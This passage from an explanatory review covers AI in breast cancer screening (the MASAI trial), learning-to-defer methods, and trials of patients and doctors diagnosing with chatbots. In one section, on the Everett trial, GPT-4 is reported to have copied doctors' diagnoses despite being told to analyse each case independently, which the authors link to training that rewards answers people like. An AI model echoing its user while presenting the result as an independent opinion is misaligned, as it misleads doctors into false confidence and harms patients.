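Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never would, and finding one of those is called overdiagnosis, because treating it harms the woman without benefiting her. The AI arm found no more grade I ductal carcinomas in situ, the lowest grade, than the control arm did, which is somewhat reassuring.

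The gain in cancer detection seems to have grown during the trial. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 5.1 without it. Subtracting those women from the final totals leaves roughly 94 cancers with the AI and 58 without it among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI and had come to trust it more, but with numbers this small the change could also be due to chance.

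### Interval cancers

Finding more cancers is only useful if they are cancers that matter, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each arm.

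| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom nobody recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, just inside the margin, so the AI-supported method passed. But the confidence interval also includes no difference, so the trial has not proved that AI-supported reading reduces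 interval cancers.

Public statements have been less careful about this than the paper. Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases". Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes their acknowledgement that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

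The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 ÷ 420 with the AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. Randomisation should have given the two arms about the same number of cancers, yet the AI arm's total is 65 higher. That arm had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

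Some of those 65 were probably slow-growing cancers that would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may well have helped the women. Others may have been overdiagnosis, and some of the gap may be chance. If the AI arm had found its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers rather than missing fewer. The next screening round should help to show how many of the 65 were cancers found early, because those can't turn up again later. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

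The results also come from one screening round, one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women.

### Sorting, scores and marks

The AI arm differed from the control arm in at least three ways. Most scans had one reader instead of two, the readers knew the risk score, and on the riskier scans they could see the AI's marks. The trial tested these changes only together, so it cannot separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks. Separating them would have required more arms, such as one with sorting but no marks.

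Sorting on its own seems unlikely to explain the gain, because it mainly takes second readings away, although it might help a little if radiologists with fewer scans to read are less tired. The scores are a more likely explanation. Hernström and colleagues intended them to create a "beneficial bias" in which radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, because they know cancer is rare there, and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring scans, where they know it is more common. This is sensible, but the score comes from the same image that the radiologist is looking at, so the radiologist risks counting the same evidence twice.

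Other studies weakly suggest that the marks raise cancer detection more than the sorting does. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that sorting barely changed detection (a ratio of 1.02, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.07), partly because each sorting study had set its threshold to keep detection at the usual level. Showing marks during a single reading gave a ratio of 1.31, but this came from only two American studies and the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.91.

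A British trial called EDITH will test parts of the package separately. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*, lists one arm in which AI replaces the second reader, one in which AI sorts the scans, and one with ordinary double reading. The trial plans to include 660,000 women, according to its page at the University of Warwick.

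A person will read every scan in EDITH, as in MASAI, where the readers' judgement affected how many women were recalled. About 7% of the scans in MASAI's AI arm scored 10, and recalling all of those women would have more than tripled the actual recall rate of 2.1%. Radiologists were told to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

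### From a fixed threshold to a learned rule

MASAI used a fixed threshold rather than a learned deferral rule. The trial's designers decided in advance that two radiologists would read any scan the AI scored 10, regardless of who was on duty or what that person tended to miss. The trial also didn't use deferral in the strict sense, because no scan was left to the AI alone.

In learning to defer, a field of machine learning, researchers try to work out from data which cases should go to a person. A system combines a model that answers with a rule for when to use its answer and when to ask the person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from the rule in the content-moderation example, which is to ask the person when they are more likely than the model to be right.

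Giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right treats the person's time as free. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a fee for consulting an expert to the expert's expected error. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and a model 70%, a mistake costs $100, and consulting the person costs $15. The expected cost is $35 with the person ($20 for mistakes plus the $15 fee) and $30 with the model, so the model decides.

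The fee is a fraction of what a mistake costs, so if a mistake cost $10,000, the same $15 would be a fee of 0.0015 and the case would go back to the person.

### Why the model's confidence isn't enough

The simplest way to run such a system is to hand a person every case on which the model's confidence is below some threshold. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. The method works well if the person is equally good at every kind of case and the model's confidence is accurate, but usually neither is true.

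Suppose a platform receives three equally common kinds of post, and the threshold is 75%.

| Kind of post | Model right | Moderator right | Threshold sends it to | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slang | 70% | 90% | Moderator | Moderator |
| Blurred images | 70% | 55% | Moderator | Model |
| Political satire | 90% | 97% | Model | Moderator |

The threshold treats slang and blurred images alike because the model's confidence is equally low for both, although the moderator is good at judging slang and poor at judging blurred images. It also leaves the satire to the model, although the moderator would judge it even better. The system is right 78% of the time with the threshold and 86% with the better choices. The moderator working alone would be right 81% of the time, so in this example using the threshold is worse than having no model.

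The model's confidence can also be wrong. Mao describes a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally not the best rule for deciding when to hand over a case, even if each handover carries a fixed penalty, unless the model is already the best possible predictor. They proposed learning a separate rule instead.

(MASAI's threshold was on risk, which sounds like the opposite of uncertainty. In screening the two nearly coincide. Even if all 338 cancers found in the AI arm had been among the 3,800 scans that scored 10, only 9% of those scans would have contained one. "No cancer" was still the likeliest answer for a typical high-scoring scan, just a less certain one.)

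### Training the model and the rule together

A model trained by itself tries to do well on every case, including those that will end up with the person. Learning to defer changes what counts as a mistake. For each training case,

loss = 1 if the model keeps the case and is wrong, or if the person gets the case and is wrong; otherwise 0.

The model's errors on cases it hands over now cost nothing, so training can concentrate its limited capacity on the rest.

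Suppose half of a platform's posts are plain spam and half are slang, and moderators judge 80% of the spam and 90% of the slang correctly. A small model could learn to be right on 85% of each, or it could specialise and be right on 95% of the spam but only 70% of the slang. Ordinary training would choose the first version because it is more accurate by itself, at 85% against 82.5%. But if moderators take the slang, the team's accuracy is 87.5% with the first version and 92.5% with the specialist.

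This advantage comes from the model's limits. In Mou and colleagues' formula for the ideal system, the model gives the most probable answer to each case, whichever person it works with. A model flexible enough to do that for every case would gain nothing by specialising. Joint training is also impossible when the buyer of a model cannot retrain it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore treat learning the model and the rule together as a separate problem from learning only the rule for a fixed model. A hospital that had bought a program like Transpara would face the second problem.

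### What a consistent surrogate loss guarantees

The loss above is hard to minimise directly. Training works by following the effects of tiny changes to the model, but this loss is always 0 or 1, so a tiny change usually leaves it unchanged. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and hope that whatever minimises the surrogate also minimises the original loss.

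Mozannar and Sontag proposed a widely used surrogate in 2020. Their trick was to treat "ask the person" as one more possible answer. The system spreads a total score of 1 over the ordinary answers and this additional one, and for each training case

surrogate loss = −log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "ask the person"), with the second term counted only if the person was right.

If the answer is yes in 70% of cases and the person is right in 80%, the average loss is lowest when the scores for yes, no and asking the person are in the proportions 0.70, 0.30 and 0.80. Dividing by their sum, 1.80, gives 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. Asking the person scores highest, so the case goes to the person, as the rule requires. The scores for yes and asking the person would tie if the person were right in 70% of cases, which is also where the rule switches between them.

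A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if, as its average approaches the lowest possible value, the average true loss from the system's decisions does too. Some sensible-looking surrogates are not. Montreuil and colleagues consider a system that chooses both an expert and whether to acquire additional information for that expert. The first expert's true loss is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without the information. Yet a natural surrogate that multiplies a loss for each of the two decisions sends the case to the second expert, however much data is available, because it counts the 0.90 against the first expert even though nobody would choose that option.

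Consistency is a guarantee about the limit, and it can be slow to take effect. For one standard surrogate, Montreuil and colleagues prove that

excess cost of decisions ≤ 2 × √(C × excess surrogate loss),

where C is an upper limit on the cost of a decision. With C = 1, getting within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate loss guarantees only that decisions are within 0.20 of the best. To guarantee 0.02, training has to get within 0.0001.

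The guarantee also assumes that training can choose among all possible models and rules, whereas real training chooses from a restricted family, such as neural networks of a certain size. For this case, Mao and colleagues discuss a second property, which is that minimising the surrogate should find a model and a rule that together make no mistakes if the family contains such a pair. Neither property implies the other, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss has the first but not the second. Mao and colleagues construct losses with both, including for systems with several experts. No loss can supply information missing from the training data.

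### Too few answers from each expert

The missing information is usually about the radiologists. To learn when a particular radiologist is better than the model, a system needs that radiologist's readings of many scans where it is known whether the patient had cancer.

A deferral rule needs data on which kinds of tumour each radiologist detects best, and in breast screening those data are hard to get. Most radiologists in the MASAI trial read more than 5,000 scans a year. At the control arm's rate, 5,000 women would have about 34 cancers, including interval cancers. If a radiologist catches about three quarters of them, a year of readings would give that radiologist's sensitivity only to within about 15 percentage points either way. The same readings could hardly show whether the radiologist is better at one kind of tumour than another.

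It can also take time to find out whether a decision was right. A recalled woman has a diagnosis once her tests are done, but an error in clearing a woman may not be discovered for two years, if at all. Mou and colleagues also point out that once a deferral system is running, it gets information about a person's performance only from the cases it sends to that person.

Montreuil and colleagues address a related problem, where training records always show how experts perform without additional information but only sometimes how they perform with it. The usual correction is to give more weight to the records that show both. If half the records do, each of those counts double, which is right on average but makes the estimates noisy. Their method uses an expert whose unaided answers are on every record. Suppose that this expert is wrong 20% of the time, and that a second expert with the additional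 information is wrong on 10% of the cases the first gets right and 60% of those the first gets wrong. The second expert's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The method can estimate the first expert's error rate from all the records, and needs the records with the second expert's answers only for the other two numbers. In tests on two datasets, training on partly complete records did better than collecting complete information on fewer records at most of the budgets they compared.

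### Limited time and tired readers

The rule is applied to each case separately, so it can send people more work than they can do. If radiologists are better than the model on 60% of scans but only have time for 20%, they should read the 20% where their advantage is largest. One way to arrange this is to raise the penalty for asking a radiologist until the rule sends them only 20% of scans. The 0.15 in the earlier example could be such a penalty, based on the length of the queue rather than on radiologists' pay.

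A fixed threshold like MASAI's has the advantage of making the workload fairly predictable. The scale was meant to give about 10% of scans a score of 10, and it gave 7.2% that score.

Workload also affects people's accuracy. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A fall of that size can change whether the person or the model should decide. For example, if a person's accuracy dropped by the same 11 points, from 80% to 69%, a model at 70% would be the better choice even if consulting the person carried no fee. Most deferral systems would not account for this drop, because they learn a single accuracy for the person on each kind of case and use it all day.

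Mou and colleagues base the rule for assigning cases to the person or the model on the person's recent record. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next, receives each new case and whether the person was right on the last case sent to them. After a run of mistakes, the system can keep more cases for the model. In tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it consistently beat a standard system that ignores time.

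The experts in those tests were simulated, though some of the variation in their performance came from real people labelling photographs. Feedback would be much worse in a real clinic, because the system needs to detect a radiologist's mistakes the same morning, and a missed breast cancer may not be discovered for two years. Even with immediate feedback, a system that stopped sending cases to a tired radiologist would have no new evidence when the radiologist came back from lunch refreshed. It would have to send some cases just to check whether the radiologist's performance had recovered.

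Another approach is to predict fatigue from the amount of work done. Mou and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that models how a person's accuracy depends on their workload so far, and learns a rule that stays within a limit on how many cases people handle. Such a rule takes into account that reading an easy scan at nine o'clock makes someone slightly worse at a difficult scan at noon, which the fee for their time does not reflect.

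## Patients and doctors diagnosing with a chatbot

A chatbot receives only what the user types, whereas a program that reads mammograms receives the whole image, whoever is using it. The chatbot also replies in prose that the user has to understand and act on. Information can therefore be lost both when the user describes the case and when the user interprets the reply.

Many patients now ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor. In a survey cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who had used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

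### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had a medical problem at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and a participant who named any condition on their combined list was counted as correct.

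Three groups used a chatbot running on a 2024 model. A control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The Oxford experimenters also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
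| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so about a third of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which means it named one in no more than about 48% of answers. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed, and participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

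### What users left out and what they didn't take away

The first drop in the table, from about 95% to about 69%, happened partly because the models often lacked necessary information and partly because they sometimes misinterpreted what users told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario was gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

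A chatbot's advice can change when a patient leaves out one detail. Two users described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency because the two messages were so similar. But sudden onset is an important clue, so the worse failure may be that GPT-4o didn't ask about it. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask about them.

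The second drop was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the users whose conversation included a relevant condition listed one in their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly more accurate than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

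A chatbot's medical knowledge may matter little here. For example, Command R+ was the least accurate of the three models when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to users. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions, although the differences between the three groups were small.

Bean and colleagues' analysis doesn't establish why people with a search engine did better. One possibility is that a health website lists the symptoms of each condition, so readers can check the list against their own, whereas a chatbot user has to think of the symptoms unprompted.

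Some of the loss may come from the role-playing. A participant paid £2.25 to act out a written case might skim it, while someone with real gallstones is unlikely to forget where the pain is. However, real patients can be frightened, and they have to describe their symptoms without a written case to draw on. The control group was role-playing too, so role-playing can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse.

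Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient, since testing chatbots on simulated patients would be much cheaper than testing them on people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and they struggled with different scenarios. Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would perform. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

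### Whether newer models close the gap

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with models released in 2026. The most similar studies suggest that a chatbot can get much of the information users leave out by asking for it. They provide almost no evidence on whether users now end the conversation with the right answer.

The best evidence on the effect of follow-up questions comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. A response counted as accurate if the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate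 than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that used standard history-taking questions (77.5%) and those that chose their own (72.1%).

All five versions ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from the interview. That model is well behind current ones. Clinicians who read the same transcripts produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not ask their own questions. The main limitation here is that Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, and a user could have read an accurate list and drawn the wrong conclusion, as people did in the Oxford trial.

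Newer models do fairly well when they get all the facts at once. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote complete descriptions of 112 psychiatric cases, typically over 500 words long, and sent them to chatbots including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of emergencies (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), but still recommended care within 48 hours in each of those cases. On the other cases, nearly all their mistakes were overestimates of urgency, whereas the Oxford participants tended to underestimate it. But a distressed person is unlikely to begin with such a complete description, and Weilnhammer and colleagues say the next step is to test chatbots that have to draw the facts out in conversation.

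A chatbot's test results can depend as much on how the test is set up as on the model. According to *CARE-Bench*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask clarifying questions. They tested five other models on similar cases, and the models scored 6.4 points higher when messages were written the way patients write than when they followed the exam format. This comparison included no human users.

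In one study at a Boston practice, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every chat, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that none met the safety criteria for cutting it short. In up to six chats, a doctor made a correction or an addition. All the patients used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether they did better than they would have without it. The patient's doctor received the transcript before the appointment, so it didn't matter much if the patient forgot or misunderstood what the chatbot had said.

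### Doctors with an ordinary chatbot

Medical training ought to help people diagnose with a chatbot, since trained users know which symptoms to mention and can judge the suggestions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students that is consistent with this. The students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with a language model and 32.4% without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model got the diagnosis, and none without it did.

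In the first well-known trial with qualified doctors, access to a chatbot did not significantly improve their scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases in an hour at the end of 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it.

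That result is now mainly of historical interest, partly because about a third of the doctors had never used generative AI. A later trial tested 92 doctors on managing patients rather than diagnosing them, and NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without.

### A chatbot that compares its answer with the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues but changed how the doctors worked with the chatbot. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse the case independently and then produce a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with GPT-4 before giving a final answer.

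The trial included 70 doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Of these, 27 saw the chatbot's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot and revised.

| | Cases scored | Score | Gain over doctors alone, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 146 | 75% | |
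| AI second | 146 | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 108 | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% or 90% | |

The paper reports the score for the AI alone as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The first is probably the rounded median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, and the second is probably the mean. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. Both groups of doctors scored lower than the AI alone, but neither difference was significant. This is augmentation without synergy, since the doctors improved but did not outperform the AI.

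The 75% comes from the first answers of the same 43 doctors who then saw the AI's opinion, not from a separate group, so part of their gain could come from taking a second look at the case. They also knew they would get another chance, so they may have put less effort into the first attempt. But doctors without AI scored almost exactly the same in the earlier trial, which suggests that these doctors were trying.

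Seeing the AI's opinion second improved the doctor's final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. This is the part of the score that would affect a patient most directly. Most of the gain was in cases where the doctor would otherwise have done badly.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to the collaborative design, because the AI alone scored about the same in both. This is plausible, but their doctors were also more used to chatbots, and only about 8% had never used one. The doctors also watched a demonstration of how to paste the entire case into the chatbot, so it always had all the information, and this may matter more than the synthesis. In the Oxford trial, missing information partly caused the first drop. Nobody has yet run a trial comparing the synthesis with pasting the full case into an ordinary chatbot, which would show how much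 the synthesis adds.

### Whoever speaks second may copy

The usual argument for having the doctor go first is the risk of anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one hears. A doctor who sees the AI's list of possible diagnoses before thinking about the case may never consider anything else.

In this trial, hearing the AI first did not visibly harm the doctors' performance. Overall scores were 3.0 points higher with the AI first, which could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). Anchoring could explain this, because the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so doctors who stuck closely to its answers would score well. The same habit would be harmful with a less accurate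 AI, or on the cases that a good AI gets wrong.

The AI anchored on the doctors, which was less expected. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but when the doctor went first, those answers were already in its input. The person running the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent lists seemed to resemble the doctors'. Everett and colleagues then checked 29 cases from each group, all involving the same two patients, and counted how often the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses.

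| The AI's list included all three of the doctor's | AI had seen the doctor's answers | AI had not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| Next steps | 52% | 24% |

When the AI had gone first, the comparison was with answers that doctors in the other group had written about the same patient. This small, unplanned check covered only two patients, but a jump from 3% to 48% is hard to attribute to chance. Everett and colleagues connect the jump with the way companies train chatbots, which rewards answers that people like.

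It's a problem because a second opinion is only worth having if it is independent. In the earlier example of a person at 80% and a machine at 85% with independent errors, when the two agree, they are wrong about 4% of the time. If the machine instead repeats the person's answer in a third of cases, its accuracy falls only slightly, to 83%, but when the two agree, they are wrong 11% of the time. A doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation commits correlation neglect, and cannot tell from the screen which agreements are independent. In the group that went first, 97% of doctors said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own diagnoses.

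Unlike a doctor's anchoring, the AI's has a simple technical remedy. The system could run the AI on the case alone, save the result, and only then show it the doctor's answers. An instruction to ignore text that is already on the page is a much weaker safeguard. (The instructions failed in another way too. In 10% of the cases where the doctor went first, the AI left out the synthesis.)

### Advice with planted errors

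Unlike these trials, one led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Lahore controlled when the AI was wrong (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

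Doctors who got sound advice scored 84.9%, and those who got partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

If the errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases must have been about twice the overall loss, or 28 points. It may have been a little less, because a doctor who noticed one bad recommendation might have started to distrust the good ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

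Combining it with Everett's trial gives a very rough idea. Suppose that sound advice adds 10 points to an unaided doctor's score, and that a flawed recommendation costs 28 points compared with a sound one. If a share e of recommendations is flawed, then

average gain from the AI = 10 − 28e.

The gain disappears when e, the share of flawed recommendations, reaches 36%. With half of the recommendations flawed, as in the Lahore trial, the doctors would be about 4 points worse off than without the AI. With one in ten flawed, they would be about 7 points better off. These numbers are only an illustration, because the two trials had different doctors and different errors. An average also doesn't show how much a particular mistake would hurt a patient.

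Experience seems to give a little protection against bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

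### Citations and traffic lights

A doctor can't check every recommendation thoroughly, so it would help to know which ones to check. Citations look like an obvious solution. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64% of the time. (The radiologists with the knee scans did so in only 16% of such cases.)

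With a supporting citation, doctors accepted correct advice far more often, but they also stopped resisting wrong advice.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switches | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor holds firm | 92% | 35% |

Whether citations improve doctors' decisions depends on r, the share of disagreements between doctor and model in which the model is right, leaving aside cases where both are wrong. Citations raise the share of disagreements that doctors settle correctly by 0.43r, from cases where the model is right, and lower it by 0.57(1 − r), from cases where it is wrong. The net effect is r − 0.57, so citations help if the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. They therefore work like a general increase in trust and do little to help doctors tell good advice from bad. However, the comparison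 isn't randomised, and answers with good citations may have been more convincing for other reasons.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal that changes from case to case. They showed 72 trained doctors six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and every doctor saw three that contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

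The interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the ratings of individual cases. The ratings probably accounted for most of the effect. In the experiment with photographs described earlier, telling people how accurate an AI was overall hardly changed how they used it, and a doctor can't tell from a general figure which three of six recommendations are wrong.

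Planted errors may also make the traffic light seem more effective than it is. The experimenters put them into advice that ChatGPT had generated, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same mistakes. But if a case is misleading enough that ChatGPT gets it wrong unprompted, the three models doing the rating may well get it wrong too, and the light will be green. A trial with the model's own errors would be a harder test, although it would need many more cases, since good models make fewer mistakes than the experimenters planted.

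### Written cases and real clinics

The trials differ in what the machine knew, what the experimenters scored and what they compared, so their percentages don't belong on one scale.

| Trial | Users | What the machine had to work with | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | What the user typed | Chatbot or usual sources | Worse at naming conditions, no difference in level of care |
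| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | What the doctor typed | With or without GPT-4 | +2 points, not significant |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | The whole case | Before or without the AI's opinion | +6.8 and +9.9 points |
| Qazi's 2025 trial | 44 trained doctors | Recommendations prepared in advance | Half flawed or all sound | −14.0 points |
| Qazi's 2026 trial | 72 trained doctors | Recommendations prepared in advance | With or without accuracy signals | +7.6 points |

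The scheme that Goh and Everett used in the trials with doctors gives each case 19 points. Four are for the final diagnosis and next steps, and 15 are for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that doctors got the diagnosis right three times out of four, and a gain of 10 percentage points is just under two points. Chatbots are very good at writing out evidence, so some of the gain could come from fuller answers that would make no difference to the patient.

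Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and ordered the tests, leaving only text, which language models handle best. A chatbot's advantage could shrink when the doctor has to find the facts first. But written cases could also miss a benefit, since a chatbot that interviews patients well might bring up something a busy doctor would not have asked about.

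The results with planted errors could overstate or understate how much a chatbot's errors mislead doctors in practice. Half of the recommendations in Qazi's trials were flawed, and doctors who saw that many errors at work would soon stop relying on the chatbot. But doctors at work would also have less time to check than the roughly 12 minutes per case that the 2025 trial allowed, and an error that appears once a month is easier to miss than one in every second case.

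There is still little evidence from ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases. It came closer to practice by giving doctors spoken AI suggestions during a simulated consultation, while they were still gathering information. It too found signs of over-reliance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, they did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot had written. However, the notes would look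 much the same if the doctors had ignored it.

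## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

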